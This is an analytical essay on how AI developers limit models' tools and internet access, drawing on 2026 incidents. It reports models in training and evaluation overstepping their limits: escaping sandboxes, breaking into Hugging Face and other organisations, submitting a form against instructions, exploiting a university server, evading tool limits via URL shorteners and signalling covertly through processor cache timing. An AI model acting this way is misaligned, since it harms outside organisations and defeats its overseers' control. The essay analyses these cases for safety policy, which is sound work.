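On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. It gained limited access and contacted another company's chatbot. NDTV and IANS's *Rogue AI threat* gives the date as 2 September, but OpenAI's statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives it as the 20th.

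OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and suspended internal use of them. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). The earlier two-week pause was slightly longer but covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for release.

During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for deciding when a training run should continue. It proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI said it was working towards that standard. It resumed training three days after publishing the guidelines, on 1 October.

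On 23 October OpenAI announced that it was training all its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's statement says the model in the September incident had escaped from an "offline world" that the company had already built, so at least some frontier training was offline before 20 September. The incident was a failure of that arrangement, which OpenAI enforced better afterwards. Several news reports nevertheless presented offline training as a response to the incident.

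### What the models lost and kept

Agents in training still have browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, they use these tools on indexed and stored web material, and can communicate only with agents they are authorised to contact. If a training task is to find a train and book a ticket, for example, the agent can search stored timetables and practise on a booking application inside the closed environment, but it cannot place an order with a real railway.

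OpenAI kept the general-purpose tools but restricted what they could access, as it had with the code interpreter in 2023. Anthropic made a similar choice in 2024, when it trained Claude to use a computer without giving it internet access.

OpenAI acknowledged that live internet access is useful for teaching models to browse, as IANS reported, but said it also gives a capable, misaligned agent opportunities to affect systems outside the company's control. It judged that alignment research, monitoring and internet security were not yet good enough to justify that risk. OpenAI considered the loss of live access acceptable because it believed that training and most evaluation don't need it.

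The rule is to last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget noted that OpenAI did not say what those safeguards would look like. The rule fits the rising burden of proof that Nakano and colleagues proposed in 2021. Without a stated standard, however, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether a later decision to reconnect the models is justified.

Business Standard reported that OpenAI kept some of the training environment's outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Constantin explains that tests need outside links so that they can run and people can watch them. Monitoring and isolation therefore conflict to some extent, since OpenAI has to secure any link it uses to watch a model against that same model.

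Physically separating the data centres from the internet would be much more expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that research teams would have to be stationed at data centres around the world, and questioned whether the extra security would be worth it. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports his view and that of an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who thought sandboxing was harder than the public assumed but still tractable.

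OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of its strongest models attack them, including an upcoming version of Astra specialised in cybersecurity. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. They revealed further weaknesses in the isolation, as did a separate examination by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI said it had made repairs and that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

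OpenAI still expects future models to discover flaws it doesn't know about. That seems likely, because these tests can only use existing models as attackers, and a newly trained model may be better at finding flaws than any of them.

OpenAI has also prepared to stop a model that escapes. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes a "Control Room" that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. People may take much longer to give that order. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A real breach could therefore continue for about an hour after being flagged, even if everyone followed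 the procedure.

### Anthropic's partial pauses

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

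Anthropic then reviewed other kinds of tests and found more incidents, which it published on 9 October. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations*, some involved US federal, state and local government websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite being told to stop before that step. In another, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, and the tip was flagged as spam. After running into an error in a university's online analysis tool, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw to run commands on the server.

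Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. It still removed live internet access from its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It also built tools to detect and block unsafe web actions, which blocked all of the reported cases. This was a fairly easy test because Anthropic already knew about those cases, and it is harder to know how well the tools handle behaviour that nobody has seen before.

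Anthropic's October rule covers evaluations, whereas OpenAI's announcement mainly concerned training. Anthropic did, however, fix or remove some training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools. Such environments would teach a model to get past the limits meant to contain it.

### Granted and seized affordances

A developer grants an affordance by giving a system a tool and leaving an action open to it. A system seizes one by breaching a limit to do something the developer's software was supposed to prevent. In the July test, OpenAI granted its agents the use of a command line, but the agents seized access to Hugging Face.

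Whether a model was granted an affordance or seized it depends on what the software enforces. Claude Haiku 4.5 disobeyed an instruction by submitting the form, but its browser did not block the submission. In that sense Anthropic had already granted the affordance, just as Replit's agent had access to the database that Jason Lemkin told it not to change. Claude Mythos Preview's commands on the university's server are a clearer case of seizure, because the tool was not meant to provide that access.

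The affordance condition concerns everything a system can do, however it came to be able to do it. Let A₁ stand for the affordances a developer has granted and A₂(I) for those that a system of intelligence I could seize. Ignoring the lack of a common scale, the developer has to ensure that:

A₁ + A₂(I) < A₀

A list of a model's tools and permissions describes only A₁. The second term probably grows with intelligence, because a more capable model can find more flaws. If A₀ also falls, more capable models narrow the gap from both sides, even if the developer's settings stay the same.

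Running many agents makes this worse. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. These numbers are only illustrative, and real agents running the same model are unlikely to be independent. But if agents can communicate, as they did in July, one agent's discovery can help all the others.

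Developers can withdraw an affordance they have granted, as OpenAI did with live internet access. This removes the easiest path to harm, and a model then has to breach something before it can affect an outside system. If a model can seize an affordance by exploiting a flaw, the developer has to find the flaw first, or notice the breach and stop it in time. In July, OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably involved until a week after the attack ended.

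These incidents undermine the assumption that a developer can keep a system's affordances low simply by not granting more. They do not refute the affordance condition, since the agents had gained the affordances they needed to damage Hugging Face, and no catastrophe followed.

They also complicate Bengio and colleagues' case for limiting affordances and goal-directedness together. A sandbox with gaps may still hold a system that has no reason to leave, but a capable system pursuing a high score may search for every gap. Containment is therefore most likely to fail when the system's goals are already a problem, so the two protections provide less redundancy than they would if they failed independently.

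OpenAI likewise now requires the limits on an agent's access to hold even against sustained, sophisticated attempts to get around them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, also states that the Hugging Face incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

### Live access in products

The offline rule does not apply to released models. OpenAI restated the rule in November but said that a model gains wider access as it moves from research to use by staff and then by customers. The company requires a safety review before each move.

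| Stage | Internet access | What OpenAI relies on more heavily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research, including training | No live access for frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Use by OpenAI staff | Staff can allow wider access, including to Slack and internal code | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring |
| Use by customers | Live access, depending on the product and its settings | Alignment and system-level controls |

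Fortune reported that work on customer-facing products continued during the August slowdown. OpenAI announced Codex Cloud on 29 September, while its frontier training was paused. Other companies also kept expanding their products. Google gave Gemini control of Mac applications the day after OpenAI published its November post.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for treating training and release differently. A model in training may behave in ways that its developer has not yet discovered or corrected, while a released model has completed its safety training and evaluations. Live access also matters much more for customers than for training. A model can practice on a stored copy of a railway's website, but it cannot use that copy to buy someone a ticket.

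The argument depends on how well the earlier stages predict a model's behaviour with real websites. A model that behaved well in the offline world may first encounter live accounts, changing pages and malicious content when OpenAI's staff begin using it. The internal stage gives the company a chance to catch problems before customers do, but the model can already reach real systems by then. OpenAI has sometimes stopped at this point, as when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

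Outsiders can also check a product more easily than a training environment. Anyone with a subscription can test whether ChatGPT will submit a form, but people outside OpenAI can't see whether a model in training is connected to the internet, so they mostly have to rely on the company's account.

Outside scrutiny of OpenAI may improve. In November, OpenAI announced agreements giving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal models, data and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR would assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The same week, California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". That number is an allegation, but NDTV reported that OpenAI had itself told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity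 linked to its agents.

### Limiting who can use Astra's cyber capabilities

OpenAI put a different kind of limit on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, by restricting access to its cyber capabilities. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though the company plans to give more people access with looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

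This restricts who may use a capability, so it does not quite fit any of the five kinds of restriction. If two customers gave Astra the same command line and internet connection, only the approved one would get help with an advanced attack. The limit is therefore aimed mostly at misuse, but it also reduces the number of places where the less restricted version runs, which should make monitoring easier.

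Approving users offers less protection against a loss of control, because it reveals little about what the model will do with its tools. A trustworthy tester can still run an agent that exceeds its instructions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while their own developer was testing them.

In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release of such capabilities and a system that confines them to a few selected organisations. It argued that attackers can already do real harm with less advanced models, and that many of the systems they target are old, badly maintained or insecurely designed. That is a plausible reason to equip more defenders, though OpenAI also has a commercial interest in selling to them. Each additional organisation with access also increases the risk of misuse, since its accounts could be stolen or its agents misdirected.

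## What drove the expansions

The table shows one change from each of the eight cases. Four rows compare different products because, in those cases, someone released new software without the earlier limit, and nobody lifted the limit on the original product.

| Case | Limit and date | Change and date | Interval | Reason given | What replaced the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web browsing | ChatGPT's browser cannot submit forms, March 2023 | Operator can, January 2025 | 22 months (different products) | Errands such as ordering groceries | Confirmation of important actions; watch mode |
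| Code execution | Codex works offline, 16 May 2025 | Users may turn on internet access, 3 June 2025 | 18 days | Installing packages; running tests that use outside services | Access off by default; lists of permitted sites |
| Outside agents | ChatGPT plugins act at the user's explicit request, March 2023 | Auto-GPT runs GPT-4 without a prompt for each step, March 2023 | 1 week (different products) | None from OpenAI, which did not make the decision | Advice to developers, from June 2023 |
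| Tool connections | OpenAI invites plugin developers individually, March 2023 | Anyone can publish an MCP server, November 2024 | 20 months (different products) | Less repeated work on connectors | Human approval recommended but not required |
| Memory | Claude's memory is for workplace customers, pending more tests, September 2025 | Individual subscribers start to get it, October 2025 | About 1 month | No need to explain context again | Adjustments after testing; users must turn it on |
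| Computer use | Anthropic advises developers to run Claude in a separate virtual machine, October 2024 | Claude works in the user's own browser, August 2025 | 10 months (different products) | So much work happens in browsers | Blocked sites; approval for purchases and publishing |
| Approval | Claude Code asks before edits and most commands, February 2025 | A classifier decides by default, August 2026 | Nearly 18 months | Fewer interruptions; fewer missed dangers | The classifier |
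| Training | Some of OpenAI's frontier models train with live internet access, until 2026 | Tightened: none do, announced October 2026 | About 15 weeks after the July breach | Alignment, monitoring and internet security not yet good enough | A stored copy of the web |

Only three rows show a developer loosening its own limit on the same product: Codex's internet access, Claude's memory and Claude Code's approvals. The reasons for these changes are more informative than the intervals, which are a poor guide to how long limits usually last because they depend on which products one compares. For example, internet access for code came 18 days after Codex launched, but more than 26 months after ChatGPT's offline code interpreter.

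### Demand and economic value

Companies loosened the restrictions mostly because doing so made the models more useful. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, claims that AI companies build agents because users want them and because it makes business sense.

Failed products are a better test of whether demand drove the expansions than company statements, since almost any company can say that its customers want its product. ChatGPT's third-party plugins let the model do many new things, but few people used the plugins, and OpenAI closed the store. It kept the underlying connections and repackaged them. This suggests that OpenAI was following demand and did not value extra affordances for their own sake.

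OpenAI also had an estimate of how useful tools might be. Its plugins announcement cited *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a working paper the company had recently released. The paper used ratings by people and GPT-4 to estimate whether a language model would let a worker do each of 19,265 work tasks in a US database significantly faster at the same quality. In the August 2023 version, about 15% of tasks met this standard with a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% did once software built on top of the model was included.

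The difference is even larger when measured by share of workers. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone, compared with up to 49% once the raters allowed for extra software and other generative models. As an example of a simple improvement, the paper points out that GPT-4 has no access to the current time, but "it's easy enough to give it a watch".

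These figures are guesses about what is technically possible, not measured gains, and three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They also cover much more than action tools. Two of the paper's examples, a legal research service that retrieves documents and a coding assistant whose suggestions the programmer accepts or rejects, don't have to act without a person. The estimate is therefore good evidence that software around a model is valuable, but it doesn't show how much of that value requires loosening a restriction.

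Measured gains are harder to find in the eight cases. The rise in code changes among auto mode's early adopters is at least linked to a specific loosening of restrictions, but more code changes don't necessarily mean better software.

Economic pressure sometimes favours tighter limits, at least on cheap access. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic banned running OpenClaw through flat-rate Claude subscriptions, which started at $20 a month. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said the subscriptions had not been designed for that kind of use, according to HotNews.ro's *Anthropic a trântit ușa în nas aplicațiilor ca OpenClaw*. Some people left their agents running day and night, using far more computing power than a typical chatbot user.

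### Better models and outside developers

Demand alone can't explain the timing of the expansions, since people presumably wanted software that would do their errands long before 2023. The contrast between Auto-GPT and OpenClaw suggests that models also had to become capable of using the access they were given.

Computer use is the clearest example of what better models changed. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that developers had previously built tools to fit the model, but that the model could now use the tools people already had. The need to build connectors had limited what models could reach, though no one intended it as a safety measure.

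It is less clear how much outside developers pushed the companies into these expansions. In some cases the developers were first. Auto-GPT came out about 11 weeks before OpenAI's function calling, and an unofficial Google Calendar server gave Claude calendar access about four months before Anthropic did.

In other cases, AI companies developed the new ability first. OpenAI had built a browsing model in 2021, and Anthropic had to train Claude to locate things on a screen before computer use worked well. Outside developers seem to lead when a new ability needs only a scaffold or a connector, while companies lead when it needs training. If this pattern holds beyond these few cases, outside developers put more pressure on limits on autonomy and connections than on limits on things models can't yet do well.

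### Rivalry

Companies often released similar products within months of each other. OpenAI released Operator three months after Anthropic released computer use. Claude Code preceded Codex by less than three months, and Claude in Chrome preceded Atlas by about two months. Google and Anthropic introduced automatic memory within a month of each other.

These dates are consistent with a race, but companies with similar models and customers could also have arrived at the same ideas independently. A product released three months after a competitor's was probably already in development when the competitor's came out. Restrictions have also come close together for reasons other than racing. Anthropic removed live internet access from its internal evaluations two weeks before OpenAI announced offline training, and both were responding to break-ins by their own agents.

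Direct statements would be better evidence, but the companies rarely cite a competitor as the reason for dropping a limit, and they have little incentive to do so. Anthropic came closest with Claude in Chrome, when it cited competing agents as a reason to work on safety, though the same reasoning makes holding back look pointless. OpenAI said in 2023 that earlier systems, including DeepMind's GopherCite, Meta's BlenderBot2 and Google's LaMDA2, had motivated its browser. This shows that OpenAI was learning from competitors' research, but not that it was rushing to beat them.

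Bengio and colleagues see competition as one of several pressures. They point to the profit motive, citing an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion US dollars. They also list national security, some groups' wish to speed AI up, and motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what suits one's interests. They argue that competition between companies and countries selects for AI systems that are more autonomous and therefore more dangerous. They compare this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both superpowers risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage.

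The eight cases support some of the listed drivers better than others. The profit motive is clear, and products did become more autonomous, but no company cited national security for any of the changes in the table. National security pressure may affect how fast companies train new models more than whether Claude can submit a form.

Motivated reasoning is hard to test for because a convenient conclusion can still be correct, and Anthropic's argument against requiring approval for every action may be an example.

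Competition may matter more when a company considers tightening a limit, because the limit would burden that company while its competitors carry on. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, Steven Adler had doubts about disconnecting data centres, particularly if one company did it alone. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its stronger security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. It accepted the delays, which suggests that competition does not always prevent a company from tightening its limits.

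Developers loosened restrictions to make language models more useful, and improvements in the models explain much of the timing. Competition between developers probably sped up the changes, but the evidence for this is mostly circumstantial.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen predicted much of this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay he has since revised. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could be a "tool". Both a tool and an agent would calculate which action best served some purpose, but the tool would explain its result to a person, while the agent would carry the action out. Karnofsky thought developers could easily choose to build the tool.

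Gwern's reply has an economic part and a technical part. The economic part is that people usually want the result rather than advice about how to get it. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive. A person who has to carry out or approve each step also slows the process down. If that person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, removing them can make the process at most this many times faster:

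1 / (1 − h)

If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, removing the overseer doubles the system's speed. The gain is modest while the software is slow, but it grows as the software gets faster.

When a model works faster, permission prompts take up a larger share of the task's time if the number of prompts stays the same. Take the earlier example of an hour-long coding task with 30 prompts, and suppose that the user spends 20 seconds on each. The prompts take 10 minutes and Claude's work takes 50, so removing the prompts makes the task only 1.2 times as fast. If a later model does the same work in 5 minutes, the task takes 15 minutes with prompts and 5 without, so removing them makes it three times as fast. The user is just as careful in both cases, but reviewing prompts has grown from one-sixth of the total time to two-thirds. These numbers are illustrative, but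 they help explain why pressure to remove approval steps grew as coding agents improved.

Gwern also argues that human oversight loses value as the AI gets better. In "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, people chose most of the moves at first. As the programs improved, human errors decided more games, some as trivial as a misclick. Anthropic made a similar case for auto mode when it compared the classifier with paid testers. The argument fits chess better, though, because the program's objective matches the player's and anyone can see who won.

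The technical part of the argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, search for missing information, keep notes and decide how long to think. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when to stop acting can always at least match a tool, because it can just answer wherever acting doesn't help.

The proof doesn't account for attackers. In Anthropic's test of Claude in Chrome, Claude was tricked into deleting email, which couldn't happen to an assistant that can only read it. An action the user never needs can still be useful to an attacker, so adding actions can make a system worse even if it normally uses them only when appropriate.

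OpenAI's offline training also separates the technical and economic parts of Gwern's argument. Models can still learn to browse, search and use applications on a stored copy of the web, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by ETV Bharat, so they keep much of the technical benefit. Only live access brings the economic benefit. If Gwern is right, the pressure to allow live access should therefore be stronger for products than for training, which is consistent with OpenAI restricting training while leaving products connected.

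Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". This makes his argument hard to refute, since the pressure may simply not have overcome the surviving restrictions yet. The cases fit the direction he predicted, but they don't show how strong the pressure is compared with a serious fear of harm, which companies had little occasion to feel before 2026.

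### Adding access while the model is weak

Some developers also gave safety reasons for releasing tools early, mainly that the current model was too weak to do much damage with them. Nakano and colleagues made this argument for WebGPT in 2021, Anthropic made it for computer use in 2024, and OpenAI made a related one for Operator in January 2025.

Safety was probably not the main reason for these releases. In its 2024 post, Anthropic answered the question "Why computer use?" by pointing to how much work people do on computers. It discussed risk later in the post, where it argued about when to release the feature.

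The argument can be correct on the day of release and fail later. Earlier sections used A₀ for the least affordances that a catastrophe requires, and suggested that it may fall as intelligence rises. Write A₀(I) for its value at intelligence I. For a model of intelligence I₁, the developer claims that:

A < A₀(I₁)

If the developer then puts a model of greater intelligence I₂ into the same product, the product is below the threshold only if:

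A < A₀(I₂)

If A₀ does fall with intelligence, the second condition is stricter than the first, so the developer would need a new argument for each stronger model, even one with no new tools. This is why Nakano and colleagues proposed a rising burden of proof.

Early release lets the developer gain experience while mistakes do little harm. OpenAI said it was rolling out plugins gradually partly to study their real-world use and safety problems. Prompt injection is the best example of this approach working. Researchers found attacks on early products, the damage was mostly limited to demonstrations, and by 2026 Anthropic's newest model resisted attacks that had often worked on its predecessor. It is less clear how much of this progress required a public release, since much of the published data came from the companies' own tests and from professional red-teamers.

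Outsiders attack weak and strong models alike, so what developers learn about prompt injection from a weak model should largely apply to a stronger one. They learn much less about how a stronger model might get around the restrictions placed on it, because a weak model rarely manages to do so.

Claude's mishaps in 2024 were harmless, such as stopping mid-task to look at photos of Yellowstone. By October 2026, the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* had reported that models used URL-shortening services to get around limits on their internet tools. They had also used browser settings and access tokens to retrieve information that websites charged for. Years of watching less capable models use computers would not have revealed much of this behavior.

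OpenAI's tests showed a similar change. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues could cite only a novel as an example of a model escaping. In 2026, Engadget reported that OpenAI's red-teaming agents had escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them. The agents also found a way to communicate by changing which data was in a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and timing how long data took to load. OpenAI had told the agents to look for security weaknesses, so the tests measured their ability to escape rather than their inclination to. The results still bear on the argument that models were too weak to be dangerous, because that argument was about ability.

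OpenAI's Operator shows how a stronger model can inherit the access given to a weaker one in a commercial product. The first model's trouble reading screens had helped justify its "Low" risk ratings. Within six months, OpenAI had given browser access to o3 and then to ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology. The company reassessed the risks and added safeguards as it made these changes.

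OpenAI and Anthropic cut live internet access from training and internal evaluations only after their agents had reached other people's systems. It would be safer for developers to state in advance the level of model capability at which they will either withdraw this access or make a new case for keeping it.

OpenAI has begun to set such thresholds for monitoring. Since August 2026, it has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol, which preceded Astra, uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

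## Can the affordances of deployed models be held fixed?

A developer that hopes to prevent a catastrophe by withholding affordances needs its limits to last for years while its models improve. The history since 2023 suggests a pessimistic argument:

1. Developers have repeatedly relaxed the limits they set on language models, or released new products without them.
2. Ordinary commercial pressure was enough to bring this about.
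3. That pressure will continue, and will probably grow as models become able to do more with the access they get.
4. Some developers will therefore probably relax limits on future models too, including models capable of causing a catastrophe.
5. Withholding affordances prevents a catastrophe only if every such model stays below the threshold A₀.
6. A safety case should therefore not assume that the affordances of deployed models will stay fixed.

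A safety case can still include a limit on affordances, as long as it explains who will enforce it and what protects people if the limit fails.

### How well the steps hold up

We can't tell from the eight cases of developers relaxing their limits what share of all limits lasted, because the cases were chosen as well-known expansions. A fairer sample is the set of limits OpenAI announced when it launched plugins on 23 March 2023. Its browser could not submit forms, its code interpreter worked offline with temporary storage, and plugins would act only at the user's explicit request.

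Within 27 months OpenAI had given ChatGPT a lasting memory, released an agent that could submit forms, and let a coding agent go online. But the original code interpreter, the product for which OpenAI wrote the offline rule, was still offline in September 2025. The approval rule also survived in a recognisable form, since OpenAI's agents still ask before many important actions. These examples are a tiny sample from one company.

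The companies' explanations were mostly about making products more useful, which supports the second step. It is less certain that the pressure to loosen restrictions will continue to prevail. Access becomes more valuable as models improve, but so does caution, and in 2026 OpenAI chose caution in its training environment.

The requirement that every dangerous model stay below A₀ is very demanding, because the chance that at least one developer lapses can be high even if each is quite reliable. Suppose five developers each have a 90% chance of keeping a particular limit in any given year, independently of one another. The chance that all five have kept it after three years is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. These numbers are only illustrative. Developers that copy each other would be more likely to all keep the limit or all drop it, and a lapse would not necessarily cause a catastrophe.

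### Objections to extrapolating from products

The argument's biggest leap is extrapolating from models that could not cause a catastrophe to models that could. When developers lifted their limits, they judged that the models were not dangerous enough to cause one, and so far they seem to have been right. A company that lets a weak model use a mouse has not shown that it would let a dangerous one do so. On this view, developers have mostly judged sensibly, and in 2026 they applied the same judgement when they restricted stronger models.

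This objection is strong, and it means the record can't establish how developers would treat a model they believed could cause a catastrophe. But developers imposed those restrictions only after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Waiting for a failure before restricting models works only if the first serious failure is small enough to learn from. OpenAI also left ordinary customers' tools in place when it released Astra, despite the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity.

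Developers rarely dropped a limit without replacing it, and the replacement was sometimes better. For example, Anthropic's auto mode caught many more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Counting dropped limits is misleading if products became safer overall.

That is a good reply to the claim that the products have only become more dangerous, but it doesn't show that affordances can be held fixed, because many of the replacements work differently. A missing network connection stops a data leak whether or not anyone recognises the leak, while a classifier has to recognise it first. When a developer makes this kind of swap, the safety case rests less on fixed limits to what the system can do and more on how well some model judges what it should do.

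Another objection is that one would expect inconvenient limits to disappear from commercial products, because those products exist to be useful. A company has less reason to connect a model to the internet if it doesn't plan to sell it. OpenAI's offline training supports this, so the pessimistic argument probably shouldn't extend to training. It still applies to deployed models, since customers pay for what those models can do.

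Some limits on products have also held, including the limit on payments. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) noted that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that could make purchases autonomously, because an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. In November 2026, Google's agent for the Mac still stopped before making a payment. The limit looks weaker outside the large companies. Stein counted a fast-growing number of public servers that can make payments, though some may ask for approval first.

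*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, suggests why payments might be a special case. They compare transport, where people can fairly easily trace an accident to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause. Companies have more reason to take care when customers know whom to blame, as they do when an agent buys the wrong thing. If that explains why the payment limit held, limits that guard against slow or hidden harms are less likely to hold. Loss of control could begin with hidden harm, since Bengio and colleagues expect a misaligned AI to conceal its goals while it is weaker than people.

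Finally, nearly all of these limits were voluntary. The record contains little evidence of what would happen if breaking one were illegal, so the argument covers only limits that companies can drop when they choose.

### More power from the same affordances

Even if every developer kept every limit in place, a more capable model could do more within those limits. Bengio and colleagues point out that skills such as persuasion and hacking widen the range of actions open to a system, because it can act through people it persuades and computers it breaks into.

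Text was the only affordance ChatGPT had in November 2022. Recent experiments suggest that text alone now gives a model considerable influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

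The toughest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could easily have been chance.

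In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed for real money with professional canvassers from a company that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence.

These results don't show that an AI could persuade people to release it from confinement. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade, so the experiments measured ability, not inclination. The participants were also paid volunteers who had little to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They had already discounted tests in which people give a £20 bonus to charity, so a £1 donation is weak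 evidence against their prediction.

The effects also faded. The AI's effect on participants' policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at follow-up, typically ten months after the conversations. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

The experiments also did not directly measure how persuasiveness grew over time. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, but those tests used different methods. The comparison makes it likely that better models are more persuasive through the same text box, but it doesn't show how much more.

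The most useful result for affordance restrictions is that limiting the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed eliminated its persuasive advantage over the coached debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

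So a restriction on affordances can work without any change to the model. But the result also shows that "text only" covers a range of settings. A developer could leave a chatbot without tools and still widen its influence by making it faster, letting it write more, or giving it to more people. The restriction that removed the AI's advantage would be very hard to sell, since few customers want to wait 90 seconds for 50 words.

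Wider use of agents with tools raises another problem. Stein notes that many agents run on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can affect all the agents built on it. If financial agents all withdrew money at once, they might cause a bank run, even though each had permission for its own withdrawal. He describes these structural risks as mostly theoretical so far.

If A₀ does fall as models improve, developers may eventually have to take access away from each stronger model to stay below it.

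### What people propose to rely on instead

Bengio and colleagues don't think any technical design, even their own, is enough by itself, so they also call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties. They argue that global coordination is the only way out of a race in which each company or country gains by taking more risk. They hope agreement will be easier if a safer kind of AI can provide many of the same benefits.

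The group also proposes using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. The guardrail resembles the classifier in auto mode, but it would have no goals of its own and would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checked. Matching the agent's capability would be expensive, and the guardrail would have to improve whenever the agent did.

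Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face would instead draw the line at fully autonomous agents, which they argue nobody should build. They define these as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Their paper sorts agents into five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next; at the middle level, the model chooses a tool and its inputs; and at the highest, it writes and runs new code. Below the highest level, developers control the code that an agent can use and can block it from contacting outsiders.

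This line is hard to apply to coding agents. Codex writes and runs its own code, but by default it does so inside a sandbox, which is a predefined constraint. Starting Claude Code in bypass mode without a sandbox removes most of the constraints with a single setting. An agent also stops being semi-autonomous if it escapes its constraints. Seventeen months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

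Mitchell and colleagues support human control with a Cold War example. In 1980, computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of rare and very serious decisions. But the people in 1980 had independent evidence to check, which a programmer answering 30 permission prompts an hour usually doesn't have.

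Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the affordance condition. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its environment. They expect that capability will probably keep increasing, and want to prevent capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. But they don't propose isolating these systems completely or having a person approve every action. They think that such a person would end up approving actions without properly reviewing them, or that a less safe competitor would win. The later experiment with paid testers fits the prediction about inadequate review well.

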